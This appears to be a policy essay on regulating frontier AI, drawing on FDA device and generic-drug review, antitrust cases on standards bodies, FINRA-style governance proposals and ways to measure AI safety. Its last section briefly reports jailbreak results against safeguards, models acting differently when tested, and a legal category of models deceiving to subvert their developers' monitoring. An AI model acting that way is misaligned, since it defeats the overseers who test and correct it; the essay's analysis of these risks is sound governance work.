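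Even if a device passes its tests, later units can be dangerous if the factory makes them badly, so the FDA also regulates makers' processes. Since 2 February 2026, its quality-system rule has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for how device makers manage quality. A maker has to control its design work and suppliers, check production, investigate complaints and correct the causes of failures. The rule doesn't specify which device to make, and a firm that sells in several countries can use much the same system in all of them. A private certificate of compliance doesn't exempt a firm from FDA inspection.

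In medical device regulation, process rules and product rules cover different failures. The maker of a Class II device has to show that the device is safe, however good its records are, and has to investigate patient complaints even if the device was equivalent to its predicate when it was cleared. An AI safety framework could work the same way if officials judge the model as well as the paperwork.

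### Generic drugs and a fixed yardstick

The maker of a generic drug also has to match an established product, but the FDA defines the match with numbers. A generic must normally contain the same active ingredient as the original, in the same strength and form. The maker doesn't repeat the trials that showed the original was safe and effective. Usually the maker gives both versions to a few dozen volunteers at different times and measures how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its concentration peaks.

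For each measure, the FDA divides the generic's average by the original's. The 90% confidence interval for the resulting ratio, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, must normally lie entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical as ratios, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

Suppose 24 volunteers take both versions, and a person's exposure to the drug varies by about 20% from one dose to another. Statisticians work with logarithms, where 20% variation corresponds to a standard deviation of √ln(1 + 0.2²) = 0.198. The standard error of the difference between the two versions is 0.198 × √(2/24) = 0.057. Multiplying by 1.717, the *t* value for a study of this size, gives a margin of 0.098 on either side. If the generic's measured exposure is 95% of the original's, the interval runs from ln 0.95 − 0.098 to ln 0.95 + 0.098, or 86% to 105% when converted back to percentages,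 so the generic passes. The table gives the results for this and three other invented studies.

| Volunteers | Measured ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 95% | 86% to 105% | Passes |
| 24 | 90% | 82% to 99% | Passes |
| 24 | 88% | 79.8% to 97% | Fails |
| 12 | 90% | 78% to 104% | Fails |

In the third study, a generic that measures only 12% lower than the original fails because the whole interval has to fit within the limits. The limits therefore don't allow a generic to be 20% weaker, although people sometimes conclude that they do. In the fourth study, the maker measured the same ratio as in the second but tested half as many people, and its product fails because the result is too uncertain. A newcomer has to supply enough data as well as a favourable average. An equivalence clause for AI could borrow this idea, so that a developer couldn't prove its safeguard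 equal to another by running a very small test.

Every generic is also normally compared with the same original. If the FDA let makers compare each generic with the previous one, and each delivered 10% less than the last, the fifth would deliver 59% of the original dose (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Using the same original prevents this drift, which can occur when medical devices are cleared under 510(k) by comparison with earlier devices.

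But the bioequivalence test works only for copies of an existing drug. A generic maker may use a different manufacturing process or different inactive ingredients, but a company with a different molecule for the same disease has to run its own trials, even if its drug is better. The test is cheap only because the original drug's trials have already shown what the molecule does, and the same amount of it in the blood should have the same effect.

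### Does easier entry make devices less safe?

Rogers examined what happened when the FDA moved established types of device to a lower class. After a move from Class III to Class II, the number of firms entering with no previous device submissions rose by 600%, and reports of serious harm did not rise significantly. After a move from Class II to Class I, new entry rose by 72%, the prices of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%, and reports of serious harm fell. Rogers compared these devices with similar ones whose class hadn't changed, and found no sign that the two groups were diverging before the change.

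Rogers attributes the fall in harm to increased liability. A maker sued by an injured patient could argue in its defence that it had complied with the Class II rules, but it lost that defence when its device moved to Class I. Most of the improvement came from larger firms. Small firms had less reason to respond, because bankruptcy limits what they can lose. If Rogers is right, a safe harbour can make products more dangerous by protecting firms that do only what the rule requires.

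These results apply to devices that the FDA already understood well enough to reclassify, such as soft contact lenses. Rogers finds that easing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a device can fail, may raise the risk. Frontier AI is at that stage, so the study gives little support for dropping review of new models. Grennan and Town (2015) compared American and European device rules in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, and their findings are less favorable to deregulation. Stricter American testing made market entry slower and more expensive, but it also gave buyers useful information about the products. In their model, American policy was close to optimal, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

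Even rigorous review misses many problems. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research by Mooghali and colleagues on 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval. Most features of the devices and of the studies behind their approval were not significantly associated with later recalls. The researchers concluded that regulators need to monitor devices closely after they go on sale, and Grennan and Town's model also favours more monitoring at that stage.

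### What AI lacks

All of these routes depend on someone having measured the product's effects on people. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, studied 27 innovative devices and found that the main clinical trial took a median of three years. A frontier model would be out of date long before such a trial ended, and a trial that waited for a catastrophe would be unethical.

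Medicine also has endpoints, the results that a trial sets out to measure, such as survival or the concentration of a drug in the blood, and doctors and regulators broadly agree on what a change in them means. AI developers can measure how many dangerous questions a model answers, but nobody has shown how that number relates to the chance of an attack. The FDA weighs a product's benefits against its risks, and the FRONTIER Act would have officials do the same. But most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm are not its users and may get little of the benefit.

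The FDA faces a version of this problem with medical devices that use generative AI. In a 2026 discussion paper quoted by DHInsights, the agency doubts that methods designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" will suit these devices. It suggests assessing their competence instead, loosely following how physicians are trained and examined. This approach doesn't need a predicate device for comparison, so regulators could give a device with an unusual design the same examination as any other. But medical examiners know roughly how a person who passes will behave with patients, and regulators would have much less reason for confidence about a model that passes.

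Without the trials and endpoints used for medicines, an AI regulator might be tempted to approve a new model because it resembles one that has caused no known harm. The EU's code already makes some allowance for models similar to safe ones. Tablets with the same molecule will do much the same thing, but models can get the same score on a biology test and behave quite differently on questions it didn't include. A company that runs an exact copy of another firm's open-weight model is closer to a generic manufacturer, though it may have removed the safeguards around the model.

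If a regulator accepts such comparisons, experience with devices suggests some precautions. It could compare every model with a fixed limit, or at least with the same reference model, so that small increases in risk don't accumulate. It could record which earlier model each approval relied on, and reopen those approvals if the earlier model turns out to be dangerous. A developer that makes its model safe in a different way would need a separate route to approval, like De Novo. The regulator could then publish the evidence it accepted, as the FDA eventually did for stents, and describe it in terms of what it showed about the risk, so that the next developer doesn't have to copy the first one's method.

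## How do standard-setting bodies limit the influence of dominant firms?

Private committees write many of the technical standards that American regulators use, and many of a committee's members often work for the firms that will have to meet the standard. These firms' engineers know the technology best, but they can also tell which wording would suit their own products. Standard-setting bodies try to limit this influence with rules about who may take part, how members vote and where the losing side can appeal.

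### What the rules prevent

The best-known American rules are the *Essential Requirements* of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that accredits other organisations to write standards. ANSI approves a document as an American National Standard only if the organisation that wrote it followed these requirements, five of which limit the influence of dominant firms.

| Requirement | What the organisation must do | What this prevents |
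|---|---|---|
| Openness | Let anyone whom the standard directly and materially affects take part, without undue fees | Incumbents keeping a rival out of the room |
| Balance | Seek members from different interest groups, such as producers, users and the public | One industry filling the committee |
| Lack of dominance | Stop any firm, person or group from using superior strength to shut out other views | A firm with few seats controlling the committee in other ways |
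| Consensus | Consider every objection and obtain more than a simple majority | A narrow majority ignoring everyone else |
| Appeals | Hear complaints about procedure promptly and impartially | A committee being the only judge of its own conduct |

For safety standards, ANSI usually requires that no interest group hold more than a third of the seats on a committee. To approve a standard, most members must usually vote, and at least two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, must be in favor. On a committee of 30, producers could hold 10 seats. If everyone votes, they need ten more votes to pass a standard and can't block one alone, because the other 20 members make up exactly two-thirds. But if six of the others stay away, the remaining 14 are only 58% of those voting, and the producers can block any standard. Small firms and public-interest groups are the most likely to stay away,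 because committee work takes staff time and travel money.

The interest groups also separate producers from users but don't distinguish large producers from small ones, so a committee can pass the balance test even when all ten of its producers are incumbents. An entrant would have to rely on the rule against dominance, and ANSI doesn't test for dominance unless an affected party complains in writing.

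Under a 1995 law and the Office of Management and Budget's circular on standards, federal agencies must use "voluntary consensus standards" instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The circular limits the term to standards from bodies with openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. An agency may still use a standard from a closed industry group, but it doesn't get the same preference.

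Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and would work. In 2000, a WTO committee agreed on six principles for the bodies that write these standards: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and attention to developing countries. Impartiality means that the process should not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions. Under the effectiveness principle, standards should set requirements for performance rather than design where possible.

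The WTO's Appellate Body applied these principles in 2012, when it ruled that a definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna was not an international standard because countries could join the group behind it only by invitation. A frontier AI body that three American companies founded, and that chose its own members, would probably fail the same test. Other countries would then have no duty under WTO rules to follow its standards. Those rules cover goods and may not apply to AI models.

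The European Union relies more on national delegates. Under Regulation 1025/2012, three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law, which is close to a safe harbour. The regulation requires the three organisations to encourage small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups to take part, and it provides EU funding for groups that represent them. At ETSI, which mainly covers telecommunications, member companies vote directly and larger ones have more votes. A 2022 amendment therefore reserved the main decisions on requested standards, including whether to adopt them, for delegates of national standards bodies, though companies can still help draft the text.

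### Steel pipes, boilers and file formats

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, publishes an electrical code that most states and many cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the pipe that protects wiring inside walls, as an alternative to steel. An expert panel had approved the change. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied's recruits included staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. Group leaders directed the steel recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

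The maker of the plastic conduit appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel group had got around the rules without breaking any. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Allied could still be liable under antitrust law. Companies may generally lobby a legislature even when they hope to harm a competitor, but the Court refused to extend that protection to packing a private body's vote, even though governments routinely adopted the resulting code. The steel makers may have had honest doubts about how plastic behaves in a fire, but those doubts were a reason to bring evidence to the panel, not to recruit 230 extra voters. They could pack the vote because membership was open to anyone who paid the fee. A cap on each interest group's share of the votes would have stopped them.

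In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a dominant firm used an interpretation of a safety code against a rival. No vote was involved, so a cap on votes would not have protected the rival. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers. McDonnell and Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 it lost an important customer to a small rival, Hydrolevel, whose device had a short delay. One of McDonnell and Miller's executives was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman to write a question to ASME, and the chairman then drafted the official-looking answer. It implied that a device with a delay was unsafe, and McDonnell and Miller's salesmen used it against Hydrolevel.

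The Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, even though the society had gained nothing, because it was in the best position to stop its volunteers from abusing its name. The code's text had not changed. An AI standard could likewise be open to all firms as written and still exclude an entrant if an incumbent's employee answers questions about what counts as an adequate safeguard.

Giving votes to countries instead of companies makes it harder for a firm to pack a vote with its allies, but the firm can still pack national committees, as Microsoft's campaign for its Office Open XML file format (OOXML) showed. In 2007 Microsoft wanted approval from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument. An industry association submitted OOXML through a fast track meant for finished standards, although the text ran to about 6,000 pages.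 National bodies vote at ISO, and each decides its position in its own committee. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined that committee shortly before it voted. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing help if they joined and voted yes, and the company later called the offer a mistake. The Swedish body annulled the vote because one participant had voted twice, and Sweden abstained at ISO.

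OOXML failed its first international ballot. ISO then held a five-day meeting on about a thousand proposed changes, and delegates voted on most of them without discussion. Enough countries changed their votes for the format to pass in 2008, and ISO rejected appeals from the national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela. OpenDocument kept its approval, so unlike the conduit vote, this one didn't shut out a competitor. But the international safeguards depended on national committees that ISO did not control, and the fast track left too little time to use those safeguards.

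### Who sits on the committees

Commercial interest can affect a standards committee even when everyone follows the rules. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards by consensus and lets anyone join. He used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each committee was, and compared standards with documents from the same organisation that set no standard, so less money depended on them. Committees took longer to agree on standards as the internet became more commercial between 1993 and 2003, and Simcoe links the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain.

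Simcoe's evidence concerns delay and does not establish that the finished standards favoured the largest firms. Delay can still help an incumbent, because its own practices serve as the benchmark until a standard exists.

JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC formed to write standards for the EU's AI Act, has had trouble with both membership and delay. Its standards are mainly for high-risk uses such as recruitment software, not for frontier models. For *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory examined 143 of the committee's members and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate members came from American companies. A headcount is only a rough guide to influence, since national bodies cast the final votes and a consultant may have many clients. Still, this one suggests that a legal duty to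 encourage small firms and consumer groups to take part doesn't bring them in large numbers.

JTC 21 also missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowed some standards to skip a final vote. People who could not attend every meeting had relied on those later stages to object.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

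In 2026 the leading AI companies turned to a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers have to join and fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Unlike an ANSI committee, FINRA can punish members who break its rules.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. At first, developers would publish safety frameworks and hire auditors once a year to check that they had followed them. Later, the FARO would adopt technical standards, and auditors would test models against those. Google wants the standards to build on efforts such as the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind and other leading labs. It also suggests drawing on ANSI, ISO and the Frontier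 Model Forum, an industry group that Google founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's framework could therefore feed directly into binding rules, though it would not be the only source.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal in July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would have developers submit models to a standards body for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and compulsorily once the tests had proved reliable. The body would design its first tests with the labs, then write secret ones without them once it had enough expertise. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority of the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

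Demis Hassabis's proposal for a "FINRA for AI" quickly won support from people who often disagree. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) quotes friendly remarks from Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. The White House considered a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, with the SEC as supervisor, but that effort stalled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

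OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing a standards body, as OpenAI confirmed in mid-September (AFP, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned to create it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

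The most detailed design comes from *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), written by a lawyer outside the labs. Thomas proposed a supervised body in April, before the labs did, and later specified the governance that their proposals had left vague. The table compares his design with theirs.

| Design | Who votes | Who pays | Who defines "frontier" | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
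| Google's FARO | A board of independent directors and industry representatives, in unstated proportions | Industry | The FARO or a federal standards agency, starting from a computing threshold | Not specified, though a federal agency would supervise |
| Hassabis's body | A board with an independent majority and open-source seats | Mostly industry | The body itself, through its benchmarks | Not specified |
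| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Membership undecided | Not reported | The authority itself | Not reported |
| Thomas's design | Elected industry members, outnumbered by independents by two or three seats | Companies that sell computing power, through a levy | The supervising agency | The board, then the agency, then a federal court |

The definition of "frontier" decides who bears the costs and who gets a say. Thomas would have the government supervisor set it, since incumbents would have an interest in drawing the line to suit themselves. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which spares a start-up the cost of testing but also leaves it no part in writing the tests it would first face when its model became good enough to compete. Thomas prefers a threshold low enough to bring start-ups with new frontier models in as voting members, since taking part costs little compared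 with training such a model.

Developers of open-weight models have the most to lose from exclusion from standard-setting. Hassabis would reserve seats for them. Under Thomas's design, companies that deploy open-weight models would follow the supervisor's rules and take no part in the industry body. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the Standards Authority's first round of assessments, but that its standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry fear that those developers would then find it hard to influence the standards.

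Appeals matter most to a firm with an unusual method. If a standards body rejects the firm's safeguard and the firm cannot appeal, it can only change the safeguard or sue. The maker of plastic conduit sued, and the Supreme Court ruled eight years after the vote.

A board with an independent majority also protects the public better than it protects small firms. Suppose six developers elect the board's five industry members, filling each seat by majority vote. Any four developers that agree can fill all five seats. The independent members might protect the other two developers, but they could easily accept the four firms' view that a demanding and expensive test is good safety practice. Reserving seats for smaller developers would protect them more directly.

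### How well has FINRA worked?

FINRA reserves board seats for firms of different sizes. Small brokers elect three governors, medium-sized ones elect one and large ones elect three. Thomas counts 12 public governors and 10 from industry. FINRA defines a public governor as someone with no material business relationship with a member firm. Even so, if two public governors sided with all ten industry governors, industry's position would win by 12 to 10. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes a related worry, "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift with them.

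FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had much weaker protection against its largest members, which cost investors money. Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that, for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths. When the buying and selling prices are both even eighths, the dealer keeps a gap of at least 25 cents a share. In 1996 the SEC concluded that dealers had gained too much influence over the NASD, which was supposed to police them, and that it had not properly enforced its rules against them. The NASD separated its regulatory arm from the market it ran and gave people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its boards.

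Two academics could expose the problem because the prices were public. Google's plan would send final audit reports to the FARO in confidence, to protect trade secrets and sensitive security findings. Some secrecy is unavoidable when a report describes how to break a model's safeguards. But outsiders would have little chance of noticing if auditors consistently favored one kind of safeguard over another, and a new entrant couldn't learn from the reports what evidence had satisfied the auditors.

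Even after the reforms, the organisation failed to pursue several warnings it received between 2003 and 2005 that Allen Stanford's certificates of deposit might be fraudulent. A special committee of FINRA's board later criticised this failure and blamed it partly on staff doubts about whether the certificates were within the organisation's jurisdiction. The fraud, worth about $7 billion, collapsed in 2009. The SEC had also missed it for years, so the case is poor evidence that a government agency would have done better.

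FINRA's record therefore supports two parts of the model: public governors and a supervisor with real power. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises, as Thomas notes, and it forced the 1996 reforms. The Standards Authority, as its founders planned it in September, would have no such supervisor and would resemble the private club that the NASD had become more than it would resemble FINRA.

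The comparison also has limits. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so a handful of them cannot easily fill every seat. A court can order someone to repay the money that stockbrokers' customers lose, but the harms that frontier rules address may be irreversible. Nguyen and colleagues add that no FINRA examination has produced a national security secret, whereas tests of frontier models soon will.

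### What Cohere and Meta object to

Cohere, a Canadian developer, is much smaller than the three founders. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, published Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* the day before the talks were widely reported. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. He calls the arrangement a cartel and cites credit ratings as a precedent. In 1975 the SEC gave three rating agencies a special status in its rules on how much capital firms must hold, but published no criteria for others to earn it. There were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top grades to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis.

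Gomez simplifies the history slightly. The SEC recognised a few more rating agencies in the meantime, but these disappeared through mergers. The SEC mainly considered whether an agency already had national recognition, which a newcomer could hardly get without SEC approval. Congress replaced this test with a formal application process in 2006. The FRONTIER Act's undefined phrase "widely-accepted" could create a similar barrier for newcomers.

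The agencies, however, gave bad ratings at least partly because the companies issuing the securities paid them. Nguyen and colleagues draw the same comparison. They propose funding the writing of standards entirely from outside the industry, letting companies fund shared testing equipment, and having public-interest organisations carry out the tests. Thomas's levy on computing power is a milder solution. It would make the body less dependent on any one developer, but some of the largest sellers of computing power, including Google, are developers themselves.

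Gomez also cites the 1985 European rules that exempted car makers' dealer networks from parts of competition law. The manufacturers had argued that they needed to control who sold and repaired cars because cars were complicated and could be dangerous. Safety can be both a genuine and a convenient reason to control a market. Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere would have to meet standards that its larger rivals wrote, but this doesn't make the precedents less relevant.

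Meta's opposition has been more effective. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against an industry standards body. 李 says the White House plan failed because Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. Stan mentions only a lack of support inside the administration, and both explanations may be true. If 李 is right, the opponents helped remove government supervision from the plan while the three companies carried on without it, an outcome at odds with Meta's concern about its rivals' influence.

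Competition could also limit the founders' influence. A rival group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has its own guidelines. Competing standards limit a dominant firm's power only if regulators, insurers and customers will accept more than one, as they could with the two document formats that ISO approved. Competition can also tempt developers to choose the body with the weaker requirements, so someone independent would have to check that both sets of standards gave enough protection.

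### Permission to cooperate

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. If the leading labs agreed not to release models until they had passed a shared test, a court might treat the agreement as a safety measure or as a cartel. The body Hassabis proposes would go further and coordinate a slowdown in development if necessary. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working together could draw the attention of antitrust authorities, and quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance.

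Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 with a narrow antitrust exemption for labs that share information about threats. Thomas wants a wider exemption for safety coordination. He suggests that until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise private industry for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust law. He acknowledges that the developers who joined would gain a "first-mover advantage" in setting norms that would probably last.

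Critics dislike that advantage. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, accuses the big companies of wanting "cartel-like policy", though he also considers coordinating on safety a very hard problem (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026).

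Different kinds of cooperation between labs need different treatment. If one lab discovers a trick that defeats everyone's safeguards, telling the others makes the public safer without harming any competitor. An agreement on release dates could also protect the public, but it directly limits what customers can buy and may give slower firms time to catch up. An agreement on which safeguards count as adequate falls between these two cases and is the most likely of the three to harm new entrants.

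In 2004, Congress gave standards bodies limited protection under antitrust law. Courts must weigh a body's benefits to competition against its harms instead of condemning its work automatically. A body that notifies the government in advance is liable only for actual damages, not the usual triple damages. The law applies only to bodies whose procedures provide openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. It doesn't protect the companies that take part, and it excludes agreements on prices or on dividing up markets. The Standards Authority could seek this protection by adopting the required safeguards it has not yet announced. A new antitrust exemption could carry the same condition, requiring the labs to admit rivals in return for permission to cooperate.

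### Why let incumbents in?

Hardly anyone proposes excluding dominant firms from standard-setting, although that would be the simplest way to stop them from influencing a standard. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, which Congress does not allow civil servants to earn. Congress also rarely exempts an agency from the slow procedures of federal rulemaking. When it has wanted both technical expertise and speed, as in finance and the electricity grid, it has often created a supervised industry body. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same freedoms, but he can find no case in which it has.

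Without such a body, competition may also make the labs less careful. An article in Lawfare describes a collective action problem in which each lab gives up a little safety to keep pace with the others. A lab may skip a slow and expensive test if no other lab runs it, even though it would gladly run the test if all of them had to. The Frontier Model Forum already includes every major lab except xAI, but it has no legal powers, compulsory membership or government supervision.

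Governments have not offered much of an alternative to standards committees. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Axios reports that the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, and that OpenAI restricted the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to avoid the same treatment. Officials who improvise with two companies can favour incumbents as much as a committee can, because smaller developers take no part in the talks. Nolan (2026) reported their complaints in August in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

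These are good arguments for using incumbents' knowledge, but they don't show that incumbents should decide how much risk is acceptable. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a government regulator set the standards, drawing on industry practice, its own analysis and independent research. The regulator could never lower a standard once set. This guards against incumbents' current practices becoming a ceiling. However, if an early standard describes one firm's method, the ban on lowering standards could hurt entrants, because an official might later treat any other method as a reduction. The ban should therefore apply to the level of protection and leave firms free to reach it by different methods.

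Thomas would use the threat of government action to impose the same discipline. He argues that once an industry body has met its legal duties, its best strategy is to write nothing more. Under his proposal, a government supervisor could therefore demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. The threat works only if the supervisor could write a competent rule, which would require its own engineers. The independent testers whom Nguyen and colleagues want to fund with neutral money would need engineers too. In both cases, someone other than the leading labs has to pay salaries that can compete with theirs.

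## Can frontier AI safety be written as a measurable outcome?

An outcome requirement needs a number that someone other than the developer can check. A rule on frontier AI could set a threshold for what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, how often incidents occur, or the residual risk of catastrophe. The public cares most about residual risk, but nobody can measure it directly, so officials have to infer it from the other three.

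### What a model can do

Evaluators mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A benchmark costs little to run and anyone can repeat it, but models soon score close to the maximum. When researchers published MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. A law that had set a limit in MMLU points would have needed rewriting within about five years.

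The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Models can then get comparable scores even if they were tested on different benchmarks, and evaluators can add harder benchmarks as old ones become too easy.

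For biological weapons, evaluators want to know how much a model helps a person. The Frontier Model Forum describes trials in which novices simulate the main steps with or without a model, and evaluators compare how often they succeed. Small trials give imprecise results. If 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 8 of 40 succeed with it, the observed success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points. The model may not help at all, or it may help a great deal. If officials treated "no significant difference" as a pass, they would reward developers for running small trials, a mistake that the FDA's test for generic drugs avoids.

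Estimates of the length of task a model can complete are also imprecise. In late 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A year later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

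Any of these tests can underestimate a model's capabilities, because someone may later find better instructions or tools for it. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, argues that capability evaluations are not on track to fill the role that governance proposals give them. Even a perfectly accurate capability score would be a poor legal limit, because a well-guarded model and an unguarded one could get the same score. It works better as a trigger for closer examination.

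### How well safeguards hold

Testers measure safeguards by attacking them. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that adding classifiers to one of its models cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a public contest soon afterwards, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking a model with this protection. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly any question.

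An average success rate can mislead, because attackers share what works. If 9,999 of 10,000 techniques fail and the last one unlocks everything, the average is 0.01%, but the safeguard doesn't protect the public until the developer blocks that technique. The effort an attacker needs is more informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that it had broken every system it tested. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

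A rule could set a measurable outcome, for example that a skilled independent team with 40 hours and a secret list of questions fails to get usable help from the model. A developer could pass by using a good classifier or by removing the dangerous material from its training data. The regulator would set the number of hours according to how much protection it wants, regardless of what the leading firm's model can withstand.

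The test result would still depend on the attackers. A team that has spent years defeating classifiers may quickly find a way past them but have little idea how to attack a model that was trained differently, so the test would favour the unusual model. The regulator would need testers with varied experience and would have to repeat the test as new attacks appeared. A model that anyone can modify also needs a harder test.

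### Why a clean record proves so little

Incident counts look more objective because they concern real events. The FRONTIER Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model; and a model using deception to subvert its developer's monitoring. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, and 24 hours to alert a law enforcement agency if the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury.

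Incident counts would depend on how closely each developer monitored its models. A firm that monitors all of its models' internal work will discover more deception than a firm that monitors a tenth of it, and so will appear more dangerous. Penalising developers for the number of incidents they report would therefore discourage monitoring.

Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to be a useful measure of safety. If the chance of one in any year is *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table's right-hand column gives the number of years without a catastrophe after which this chance falls to 5%, the usual threshold for ruling out a value of *p*.

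| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Chance of five clean years | Clean years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95.1% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | About 30,000 |

Suppose an official thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. After five years without an incident, the official should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 51%. Even that small update assumes that the risk stays constant, whereas developers release more capable models every year.

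Near misses are more common than catastrophes, but counting them adds little evidence about the risk of catastrophe. If developers report 20 serious incidents in a year and none becomes a catastrophe, the record can't rule out, at the same level of confidence, a 13.9% chance that each would have become one. That implies an average of nearly three catastrophes a year. To justify a lower figure, someone has to study how the incidents happened and argue that other barriers would have kept them from becoming catastrophes, which is a good reason to require detailed reports.

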